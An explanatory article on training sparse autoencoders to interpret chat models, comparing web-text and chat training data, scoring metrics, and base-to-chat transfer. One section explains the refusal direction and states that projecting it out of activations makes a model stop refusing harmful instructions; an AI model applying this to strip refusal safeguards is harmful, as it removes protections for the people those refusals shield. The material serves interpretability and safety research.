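# Chat data and web text in the training of sparse autoencoders for chat models

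## What a sparse autoencoder learns from, and what counts as chat data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs a language model's internal activations by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what neural networks compute, turned to SAEs because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, whereas many of the directions in an SAE's dictionary respond to something a person can name. An SAE trains on activations alone, without labels, so its dictionary depends on the text the language model was processing when researchers recorded those activations. For most public dictionaries, that text was web pages and similar documents. However, much of the research that uses these dictionaries is about how chat assistants behave in conversations, such as when they refuse a request.

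### The training objective

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token. That vector is the activation, $x$. Many SAEs read it from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a release of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, write the network as an encoder followed by a decoder:

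$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes $f(x)$ by multiplying the activation by a matrix, adding a bias, and applying a function $\sigma$ that sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its entry in $f(x)$, to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each entry and its column together are called a latent. Lieberum and colleagues prefer that word to "feature" because it distinguishes the learned direction from the concept it may represent, and training does not guarantee that the two match. Their autoencoders have between about 16,000 and a million latents, far more than the activation has dimensions.

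In the standard design, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the loss for one activation is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latents' activations, with weight $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code but more reconstruction error. Training also keeps every decoder column at length one, because otherwise shrinking $f(x)$ and lengthening the columns to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

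The penalty also makes latent activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. For example, suppose an SAE has one latent, whose correct activation is 1, and $\lambda=1$. The SAE then minimises $(1-f)^2+f$, which is lowest at $f=1/2$, so it reconstructs the activation at half its correct size. Newer designs avoid most of this shrinkage by controlling the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest entries and zeroes the rest, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every entry below a learned threshold.

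These designs differ in how they enforce sparsity, but they all minimise an average over the tokens of a training set:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(x_i)$$

If a share $p$ of the training tokens comes from chat data (the mixture ratio), this average equals $(1-p)$ times the mean loss on web text plus $p$ times the mean loss on chat data. At $p=0$, an SAE cannot lower the average by representing a pattern that occurs only in conversations. It may still represent such a pattern if the directions it learned from web text happen to cover it.

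### How researchers score a dictionary

L0, one of three numbers that recur in almost every study, is the average number of latents active per token. If three tokens activate 40, 60 and 80 latents, L0 is 60. A lower L0 means a sparser code.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives it as

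$$1-\frac{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j)}$$

where $j$ runs over the coordinates of the activation. Take an activation with two coordinates whose variances are 4 and 6. If the errors have variances 0.5 and 1.5, the explained variance is $1-2/10$, or 80%. Lieberum and colleagues report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and compute it slightly differently, as the mean squared error divided by the error of always guessing the dataset's mean. The two versions part ways when an SAE is off by a constant amount, which the variance formula ignores and the squared error counts. Either way the denominator is the spread of activations in the test text, so 80% on web text and 80% on chat data need not mean errors of the same size.

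Loss recovered measures what the errors do to the model's predictions. Researchers run the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations, a step known as splicing, and record the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token. They compare it with the loss of the untouched model and with the loss when they set the activations to zero:

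$$1-\frac{CE_{\text{spliced}}-CE_{\text{clean}}}{CE_{\text{zero}}-CE_{\text{clean}}}$$

With a clean loss of 2.0, a spliced loss of 2.3 and a zeroed loss of 12.0, the score is $1-0.3/10$, or 97%. The measure is still used under various names. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), for example, reports it as the "CE loss score".

Loss recovered can be high even when a dictionary's reconstructions make the model's predictions noticeably worse. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained a web-text dictionary on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, and scored it on web text. L0 was 63, explained variance 80.81% and loss recovered 97.11%, yet splicing in the reconstructions raised the loss by 0.280 per token. Those figures imply that zeroing the activations raises the loss by about 9.7, and nearly any reconstruction scores well against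 that baseline. A rise of 0.280 lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about a quarter, as a geometric mean over tokens. Lieberum and colleagues use the raw rise in loss as their main measure of fidelity.

All three measures are also averages over a test text. Few tokens in that text come just before a refusal, so a dictionary could miss what is distinctive about those moments with little effect on its scores. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran eight evaluations on more than 200 SAEs and found that better sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. They regard the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

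### Base models, chat models and the template

Developers make a chat model in two stages. First, they pretrain a base model to predict the next token in a huge corpus. Then they train it further on conversations, often followed by reinforcement learning from human ratings, to make it answer as an assistant. The second stage changes the weights, but Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide explains that a chat model still continues a sequence of tokens, and that a conversation has to be given to it as one.

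The chat template does the conversion by inserting control tokens, reserved symbols that mark where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* uses the question "What is Cramer's Rule?" as an example. On a web page, those four words would appear with other prose around them. A Gemma chat model (up to Gemma 3) receives a control token that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, the question, a control token that closes the turn, another line break, the opening token again, the word "model", and a last line break. The input ends there, and what the model writes next is the reply. In a longer conversation, a closing token follows the reply and the user's next turn opens in the same way.

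Chat templates can differ even between models built from the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts the user's words between two bracketed instruction markers, while the template for Zephyr-7B, which shares its base model, marks each speaker with a role token. Google changed its control tokens with *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*. According to Hugging Face, using the wrong control tokens drastically reduces performance. If a prompt lacks the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may also continue the user's message instead of answering it.

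A templated conversation contains token positions that ordinary web text lacks, and the activations there can be unusual. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for a chat model, they excluded the tokens that open the user's turn, partly because the activations at those tokens are much larger than elsewhere.

### Four choices behind "chat data"

The term "an SAE for a chat model" does not specify which model supplied the activations, what text that model processed, whether the text used the chat template, or who wrote the replies. Studies have used almost every combination of these choices.

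Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They put the input in the chat template, but the text inside it was the same sort of pretraining document they had used for the base model, with no conversation in it. Kissane and colleagues did the same with the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code, presenting each document as though a user had typed it. They also did the reverse, running a base model over templated conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of exchanges between users and chatbots. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a plainer case, an SAE for the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Its developers had joined the text together and cut it into equal lengths. In *Breaking the Block* (2025), Li, Ye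 and colleagues object to this joining and cutting for chat models because it lets the model attend to unrelated material in the same block.

Authorship of the replies is the easiest of the four to overlook. The replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many different models, so a model that reads them is mostly processing words it would not have chosen. Rollouts, which are replies generated by the model under study, avoid this mismatch but have to be generated first. Kissane and colleagues suggest that rollouts might give better dictionaries but did not try them. Some training sets rely on users' requests instead. *Less is Enough* (2026) describes an SAE trained on about 711,000 queries drawn from chat and instruction datasets.

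| Choice | Settings | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Base or chat | The weights that produce the activations | Lieberum and colleagues: mostly base models, with a smaller set on one chat model |
| Text | Web text, chat data or a mixture | The subjects and situations the model reads about | Kissane and colleagues: the Pile against LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Chat template | Wrapped or plain | Whether control tokens and speaker roles appear | Lieberum and colleagues: plain documents for base models, wrapped ones for the chat model |
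| Reply author | The model under study, other models or people, or no replies | Whether the model reads words it would have produced | Kissane and colleagues: replies from various models |

The four choices apply to testing as well as training. Lieberum and colleagues, for instance, trained on wrapped documents and tested on the chat model's own rollouts, so a good score is some evidence that the autoencoder transfers from one kind of text to another.

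### Web-text dictionaries, conversational behaviour

There is clear demand for tools that work on assistants. Google's *Gemma Scope* page for developers lists refusal mechanisms and specific chat behaviours among the things its SAEs can help to analyse, and Google DeepMind (2025) advertises tools for the chat versions of Gemma 3. Yet public SAEs are trained mostly on web text, and researchers apply SAEs trained on documents to dialogue even with the largest models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 136 billion tokens from the pretraining distribution. The study applied that SAE to chat conversations on post-trained versions of the model.

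An SAE can be run on activations unlike those in its training set, because the encoder accepts any vector of the right length and the decoder always returns a reconstruction. For the same reason, it gives no warning when the activations are unfamiliar. To check whether the reconstruction has kept the part that matters for an assistant's behaviour, researchers need to know beforehand what that part looks like, and for most behaviours they don't know this.

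### The refusal direction

Refusal is the main exception. Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model declines a request, and they found this in 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The recipe is a difference in means. Researchers give the model a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the last token of each prompt, average within each set, and subtract:

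$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

If the harmful prompts average $(3,1)$ and the harmless ones $(1,1)$, the refusal direction is $(2,0)$. Many studies then divide this by its length to get the unit vector $\hat{r}=(1,0)$. Kissane and colleagues use 64 pairs of instructions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the same method with 450 prompts of each kind, all in chat format. If such a prompt ends by opening the assistant's turn, its last token is part of the template rather than the user's words. The direction then comes from a position that plain web text does not contain.

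Two interventions show that the direction causally affects refusal. When researchers replace each activation $a$ with $a-(a\cdot\hat{r})\,\hat{r}$, which removes its component along the direction, the model stops refusing harmful instructions. Adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers can therefore test a dictionary without interpreting individual latents, by computing $r$ from the model's real activations and again from an SAE's reconstructions, then comparing the two vectors.

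*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models refuse for different reasons and in different styles, which is hard to reconcile with a single direction controlling refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) applies the difference in means at a token of the instruction itself and obtains a second direction, for harmfulness. Adding either direction made a Llama 3 model refuse harmless requests, but the two had opposite effects in another task designed to separate them. A dictionary could therefore represent harmful content well and still miss the refusal direction, so a latent that activates on harmful words is weak evidence that the dictionary has captured refusal.

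## The theoretical case: how often a concept occurs decides whether it gets a latent

Web text often mentions bombs and poisons, but it seldom contains requests to an assistant that the assistant would refuse. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and using them on common concepts reduces its training loss more than using them on rare ones. In theory, an SAE trained on web text should therefore have a latent for dangerous subjects but none for refused requests.

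### What a latent is worth

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocation. Suppose that concept $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and that the SAE gives it $n_i$ of its $N$ latents. If each latent serves only one concept, and the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other, the average loss is

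$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

where $L_i$ is the loss that concept $i$ adds when it is present. In the simplest case every concept has a single direction and a strength of 1. Without a latent, the SAE misses the concept and incurs an error of 1. With a latent, it incurs only the sparsity cost, $\lambda$. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and the best allocation gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common concepts.

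The sparsity penalty does not itself count against rare concepts, because it applies only when the latent is active and so shrinks with frequency just as the benefit does. If $\lambda$ is below 1, even a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens is worth a latent, provided the SAE has one to spare. The penalty does exclude weak concepts. For a concept of strength $s$, the optimal activation $f$ minimises $(s-f)^2+\lambda f$, and the latent reduces the average loss by $p_i(s-\lambda/2)^2$, or by nothing if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, a latent for a concept of strength 3 reduces the loss about ten times as much per use as one for a concept of strength 1, so the stronger concept could be ten times rarer and still be equally worth a latent.

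Frequency also matters because concepts compete for a fixed number of latents and because rare concepts supply few training examples. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* trained each of its dictionaries on 400 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have appeared 40 times in each run, giving training few chances to align a latent with it.

Real directions are not at right angles, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a related result without that assumption. They rank concepts by frequency in the SAE's training text and write $T(m)$ for the summed frequencies of all concepts below rank $m$. A well-trained SAE with $m$ latents then recovers every concept for which

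$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. The guarantee is loose. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, it covers a number of concepts that grows only with the square root of $m$, although SAEs recovered many more in the study's simulations. It also requires a suitable sparsity setting and training text in which no two concepts always occur together.

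### The threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

The main evidence from a large language model comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model, and checked which concepts had latents. They checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept had a single-word name with few other meanings.

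To check coverage, the researchers gave the model a phrase naming the concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. To estimate how often a concept occurs, the researchers searched a sample resembling the SAEs' training data for the word with a space on either side.

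Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents (those that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). This threshold was similar in all four categories.

| Latents in the SAE | Share dead | Alive latents (approximate) | One divided by alive latents |
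|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of alive latents, the three curves nearly coincided. Each curve rises gradually, so the threshold is the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of getting a latent, not a sharp cutoff. By extrapolation, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list every borough.

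However, it is unclear whether the threshold depends on how often a concept occurs in the model's training data or in the SAE's. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's pretraining data, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other, and Templeton and colleagues point out that their test can't separate the two. The difference matters for chat models because training on conversations could make refusal prominent inside a model even if refusals are rare on the web. If an SAE trained on web text then lacked a latent for refusal, the cause would be the SAE's training text alone. Separating the effects of the two datasets requires keeping the model fixed and changing the SAE's text.

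*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* does this for refusal, and its chat dictionary captured the refusal direction better. It also cites a claim by Bricken and colleagues (2024) that adding synthetic text about bioweapons to an SAE's training data produced more latents on that subject. Peng and colleagues changed the text more broadly, using models that turn a whole passage into one vector. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary had a close match in a dictionary trained on different text, and directions for concepts common in both texts were more likely to match. Some of the mismatches would occur even with the same text, because SAEs that differ only in their random starting point also learn somewhat different dictionaries.

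The concepts in Anthropic's test were also unusually easy to count. A text search can find "beryllium" but not every request that a model would refuse. The claim that such requests fall below the threshold in web text is therefore less well supported than the threshold. Kissane and colleagues present that claim as an intuition about their dictionary of roughly 32,000 latents.

### Rare concepts when latents are plentiful

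Competition for latents is only part of the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents, enough for every direction to have its own.

A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common, but 43% when their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000. Almost all the directions it recovered in the second test were among the most common. Since the SAE had one latent available per direction, the drop suggests that rare examples are hard to learn from, though it may also reflect how little they contribute to the loss. Three other designs recovered only 7–9% in the second test, but they had recovered almost nothing in the first, so their results are weaker evidence about the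 effect of frequency. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the second test, so explained variance did not indicate how many directions each had missed.

If scarce examples are part of the problem, adding latents without adding data may help little. Changing the training text directly increases the number of examples.

### Adding chat data or widening the dictionary

Let $a$ be the mixture ratio, and let $p_{\text{chat}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ be a concept's frequencies in the two kinds of text. Its frequency in the mixture is

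$$p_{\text{mix}}=a\,p_{\text{chat}}+(1-a)\,p_{\text{web}}$$

For a concept that is more common in chat, setting this equal to a threshold $t$ and solving gives the smallest sufficient share:

$$a=\frac{t-p_{\text{web}}}{p_{\text{chat}}-p_{\text{web}}}$$

Take some invented numbers. A concept occurs on 1 in 1,000 chat tokens and 1 in 10 million web tokens, and the threshold is 1 in 100,000. Then

$$a=\frac{0.00001-0.0000001}{0.001-0.0000001}\approx 0.0099$$

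so a mixture with about 1% chat data is enough. In a run of 400 million tokens, that is 4 million tokens of chat, and the concept appears about 4,000 times instead of 40. The cost to the rest of the dictionary is small, since concepts found only on the web become 1% rarer. At a share of 50% they would become half as common, and those less than twice as common as the threshold would fall below it. The formula treats the threshold as fixed, which is reasonable for small shares. At larger ones, many new chat concepts compete for the same latents and the threshold itself may move.

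Since $a$ cannot exceed 1, no mixture can raise a concept's frequency to the threshold if the concept is too rare in chat as well. If a behaviour occurs on 1 in a million tokens of ordinary conversation, even a dictionary trained entirely on chat would probably lack a latent for it at this threshold. The developer would have to select conversations that contain the behaviour, or use a wider dictionary.

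Doubling the number of alive latents in the example halves the threshold to 1 in 200,000, but the concept, at 1 in 10 million web tokens, is still fifty times too rare. Getting a latent for it from web text alone takes a hundred times the original number of alive latents. Templeton and colleagues reason that if each concept must appear some fixed number of times in an SAE's training data, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of latents. Compute scales with the product of the two, so a hundredfold increase in both takes 10,000 times as much compute. The increase could be larger still, because many of the added latents may be dead. Anthropic's largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as its smallest but only about 12 times as many alive.

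Some of the added latents may also go to concepts the dictionary already covers. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest, an effect called feature splitting. Michaud and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility, in which some concepts occupy a curved surface instead of a single direction and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering that surface with ever more specialised latents. In one simulation with a single common concept of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they let the strength of such a concept vary, which they consider more realistic, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension.

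Wider dictionaries also add latents for new concepts. Anthropic's two larger dictionaries contained a group of latents for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 latents, so most of the original directions survived instead of splitting.

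A developer can also widen a dictionary without knowing beforehand which concepts it lacks. Choosing better data takes far less compute, but it helps only with concepts that the data contains. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* leaves open whether wider web-text dictionaries would fix the problem with refusal, and proposes testing the public ones for Gemma 2 9B, which have up to a million latents. By Anthropic's rule of thumb, a million alive latents would probably be enough if the relevant concept occurs at least once in a million tokens of web text.

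### If assistant behaviour reuses common concepts

This argument assumes that assistant behaviour needs its own latents, which may be false. People on the web also decline requests, apologise and warn each other of danger. If a chat model's refusal is a combination of concepts like these, a web-text dictionary could reconstruct it without a latent for refusal. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Comparisons of individual latents in base and chat models provide some evidence of how far chat training reuses old concepts.

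If the SAE can reuse existing latents to represent a concept, the concept also has to occur more often to get its own latent. Suppose that four existing latents, at right angles to each other and each with strength 0.5, together make up a concept of strength 1. With $\lambda=0.1$, replacing them with one dedicated latent would reduce the loss by about 0.09 each time the concept occurs, nearly all of it from the smaller sparsity penalty. For a concept that no existing latent covers, the reduction is about 0.9. The first concept therefore has to occur about ten times as often for a dedicated latent to reduce the total loss by the same amount.

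The frequency argument predicts which concepts will lack a dedicated latent, but a sparse autoencoder may still reconstruct a concept well without one. For refusal, the prediction would fail if a few latents trained on web text combined to give an accurate refusal direction. It would gain support if the reconstruction were poor or needed many loosely related latents, and if it improved when chat data made refused requests more common.

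### Data that is too narrow

Training only on conversations that end in refusal would make refusal very frequent in the data, but might split it across many latents. Kissane guesses that a very narrow dataset would cause an inconvenient amount of feature splitting. Such data contains few concepts, so an SAE of the usual width can use its spare latents for niche combinations of them to lower its sparsity penalty. A researcher might then find dozens of latents for particular kinds of refused request and none for refusal in general. A narrower dictionary might avoid this, though Kissane has not tested either idea.

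The condition in Peng and colleagues' theorem suggests another risk, which is that an SAE cannot separate two concepts that always occur together. If every training prompt led to a refusal, the SAE could not distinguish an upcoming refusal from the end of a prompt. The training set needs harmless requests for contrast. To separate refusal from harmfulness, it also needs harmful requests that the model answers, or harmless ones that it refuses.

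## Reconstruction tests: can web-text dictionaries rebuild a chat model's activations?

If chat training mostly reuses concepts that the base model already had, an SAE trained on the base model should also reconstruct the chat model's activations. Researchers can test this by applying an SAE trained on one model to the other model's activations and measuring how much worse it does, which doesn't require interpreting any latents. For most pairs of models, it does only a little worse on the standard measures. However, most of these tests change the model but not the training text, so they are only indirect evidence about whether web text is the wrong training material.

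Here, a base-model SAE is one trained on the base model's activations, and a chat-model SAE is one trained on the chat model's activations, regardless of the input text.

### Swapping SAEs between a base model and its chat version

Lieberum and colleagues build on an experiment that Kissane and colleagues ran in July 2024, before they compared training texts in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. For each of Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, Kissane's team trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, both at the same middle layer of the residual stream. The Mistral SAEs had about 131,000 latents and the others about 33,000.

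All six SAEs learned from the Pile. The main test also used the Pile, between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of it, without a chat template. The swap therefore changed only which version of the model had supplied the training activations. The team left out unusually large activations, mostly at special tokens, which made up less than 1% of the total and which the SAEs could not transfer to. These are the results on the three chat models:

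| Chat model | SAE trained on | L0 | Loss recovered | Rise in loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 101 | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 126 | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 27 | 95.75% | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base model | 18 | 97.64% | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat model | 60 | 99.40% | 0.06 | 79.1% |
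| Gemma v1 2B | Base model | 219 | 25.32% | 6.99 | −1,499% |

On Mistral, the two SAEs scored almost the same on loss recovered but differed more on explained variance. The base-model SAE's squared error was about a quarter larger, even though it had about a quarter more active latents.

On Qwen, the base-model SAE harmed the model's predictions less than the chat model's own SAE did, but it explained 17 percentage points less of the variance. The two measures can rank SAEs differently because explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whereas the loss depends only on what later layers use to predict the next token.

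Transfer from the chat model to the base model was weaker on Mistral. Splicing the chat-model SAE into the base model raised the loss by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own SAE, and the chat-model SAE explained 52.6% of the variance, compared with 68.1%. Sparsity may account for part of the gap, since the chat-model SAE had 72 active latents on average and the base model's own had 95.

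Transfer clearly failed on Gemma v1, with an explained variance of −1,499%. The squared error was about 16 times the variance of the activations, so always guessing the average activation would have been far better. The SAE trained on the chat model's activations did very well, so those activations are not inherently hard for an SAE to learn. The team attributes the failure to Gemma v1's base and chat weights differing much more than those of other base and chat pairs. That is plausible, though it rests on one failed pair. Transfer works on Gemma 2, so the problem does not affect every Gemma model.

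### From web text to the model's own replies

A chat model reading the Pile is not doing what developers trained it to do. The team therefore ran a second test on about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of requests for training assistants. Each chat model wrote its replies by always choosing the most probable next token, and the team then spliced the SAEs in at the reply's tokens only. The SAEs were the same ones as before, so none of them had learned from conversations. For Mistral, the two tests compare as follows:

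| SAE trained on | Test text | L0 | Mean squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Pile | 101 | 1,054 | 69.2% |
| Base model | Pile | 126 | 1,327 | 60.9% |
| Chat model | Rollouts | 168 | 1,860 | 54.4% |
| Base model | Rollouts | 190 | 2,060 | 49.7% |

The chat model's own SAE explained 14.8 percentage points less of the variance on rollouts than on the Pile. The base-model SAE explained less of the chat model's variance than the chat model's own SAE did, by 8.3 points on the Pile and 4.7 on rollouts. For Mistral, changing the text therefore reduced explained variance more than changing the model the SAE was trained on, and even the SAE trained on the chat model itself reconstructed only about half the variance in that model's replies. The team concluded that training on some instruction data might help.

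These percentages have different variance baselines, however. Dividing each squared error by the unexplained share recovers the total:

$$\frac{1054}{1-0.692}\approx 3420,\qquad \frac{1860}{1-0.544}\approx 4080$$

The chat-model SAE's squared error was 76% higher on Mistral's replies than on the Pile, but its unexplained share of the variance was only 48% higher, because Mistral's activations varied about a fifth more on the replies. The SAE also had 168 latents active on the replies, compared with 101 on the Pile, and extra latents normally improve a reconstruction. Adjusting for either difference makes the effect of the text look larger. The gap between the two SAEs is probably also a little larger than it appears, because the base-model SAE used more latents in both tests.

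The results for Qwen are less clear. The chat-model SAE's explained variance was 9.5 points lower on rollouts than on the Pile. The base-model SAE trailed it by 16.9 points on the Pile and 9.6 on rollouts, so the model seems to matter at least as much as the text. But the base-model SAE had only about two-thirds as many latents active, which must account for some of the gap. Explained variance is also misleading here. The base-model SAE explained less variance on rollouts (57.0%) than on the Pile (59.2%), even though its squared error fell from 344 on the Pile to 303 on rollouts, because Qwen's activations varied less on its replies.

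In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem with L0 by using TopK SAEs that always have 100 latents active. They trained the SAEs on SlimPajama, a large web-text collection, using three layers from each of six base models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. When the base model processed conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M instead of web text, the fraction of variance unexplained rose by about 5%. When the chat model processed the same conversations, it rose by another 2–3%. SAEs trained on the chat models with chat data did about 9% better than those transferred from the base models, despite having a quarter as many training tokens.

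That agrees with the Mistral result and covers many more models. The exact split between the effects of text and model is less certain, because Galichin and colleagues always changed the text first. On Mistral, changing the model hurt reconstruction nearly twice as much on the Pile as on rollouts, so changing the model first could give a different split.

The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with little degradation in any condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' pretraining data. That would explain why the base and chat versions behave alike, but it explains less well why reconstruction degraded so little when the text changed, since the SAEs were trained only on SlimPajama.

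Transfer is harder to measure on user prompts. On Mistral's prompts, splicing in the chat-model SAE lowered the loss from 3.25 to 3.17, and on Qwen's the base-model SAE lowered it from 4.20 to 3.69. Chat training teaches a model to write replies but doesn't maintain its ability to predict what users will type, so an error in its activations can improve those predictions by accident. Loss recovered can therefore exceed 100% without the reconstruction being better than the original. Lieberum and colleagues saw the same effect on Gemma 2 and explain it the same way. For prompts, explained variance is more useful than loss recovered.

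### Gemma 2 and the re-weighting hypothesis

Lieberum and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger and newer model. They sampled requests from the data that Google had used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra, had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies, and reconstructed the activations with base-model SAEs and chat-model SAEs. Splicing in the base-model SAEs raised the loss almost as little as splicing in the chat-model SAEs. The gap in the fraction of variance unexplained was wider, although the base-model SAEs still did reasonably well. Rescaling the chat model's activations to the average size of the base model's did not help, so the difference in average size alone does not explain the gap.

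SAEs trained on base-model activations and SAEs trained on chat-model activations had nearly equal losses on real replies, which shows that taking activations from the base model does little harm. But neither kind was trained on conversations, because the chat-model SAEs were trained on template-wrapped documents. The test therefore does not show how either kind would compare with an SAE trained on chat data.

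To explain why the two measures differ, Lieberum and colleagues propose that chat training does two things. It re-weights concepts the base model already had, and it adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. Suppose, for example, that a base model's activation contains concept A at strength 2 and concept B at strength 1, in directions at right angles. After chat training the strengths are 1 and 2, and there is a new concept C at strength 1. An SAE trained on the base model can follow the change in A and B, since it has both directions. It misses C, which makes up one-sixth of the activation's squared length:

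$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+2^2+1^2}=\frac{1}{6}$$

If later layers barely use C to choose the next token, the loss hardly moves.

Galichin and colleagues provide some evidence for the re-weighting half. One could object that base-model SAEs transfer only because the two models' activations are nearly identical. To test that, they gave a base model and its chat version the same web text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13–17% of the total. On those tokens they compared the SAE's error in reconstructing the chat activation with the error from simply using the base activation in its place:

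$$\frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\,\hat{x}_{\text{chat}})}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\,x_{\text{base}})}$$

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE captured some of what chat training had changed, using only directions it had learned from the base model. The rest could be new concepts or the error that any SAE makes, and the ratio does not separate the two. The test also used web text, where new chat concepts are least likely to appear.

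A concept can have little effect on next-token prediction because it barely matters anywhere, or because it matters a great deal on very few tokens. Refusal is of the second kind. It changes a whole reply, but most replies are not refusals, and most words in a refusal are easy to predict once the model has begun it. So even if the hypothesis is right, the concepts that a base-model SAE misses could include the ones that safety researchers most want to study.

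### Other layers and other kinds of fine-tuning

The July 2024 experiment used only middle layers, but public suites can cover the whole network. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), for example, trained 256 SAEs across every layer and sublayer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone who applies them to the chat version relies on transfer at the layer they choose. Galichin and colleagues tested layers about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through each of their six models, and transfer held up at all three depths.

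*DLM-Scope* (2026) inserted two kinds of SAE into the base version of Dream, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. One kind was trained on the base version and the other on the instruction-tuned version. The two had very similar effects on the loss across the layers. Their explained variance also matched closely in the middle layers but could differ more clearly in the early ones, notably at layer 1. This is only indirect support for relying on the middle layers when using base-model SAEs on a chat model, because the test measured transfer in the opposite direction, from the instruction-tuned version to the base version.

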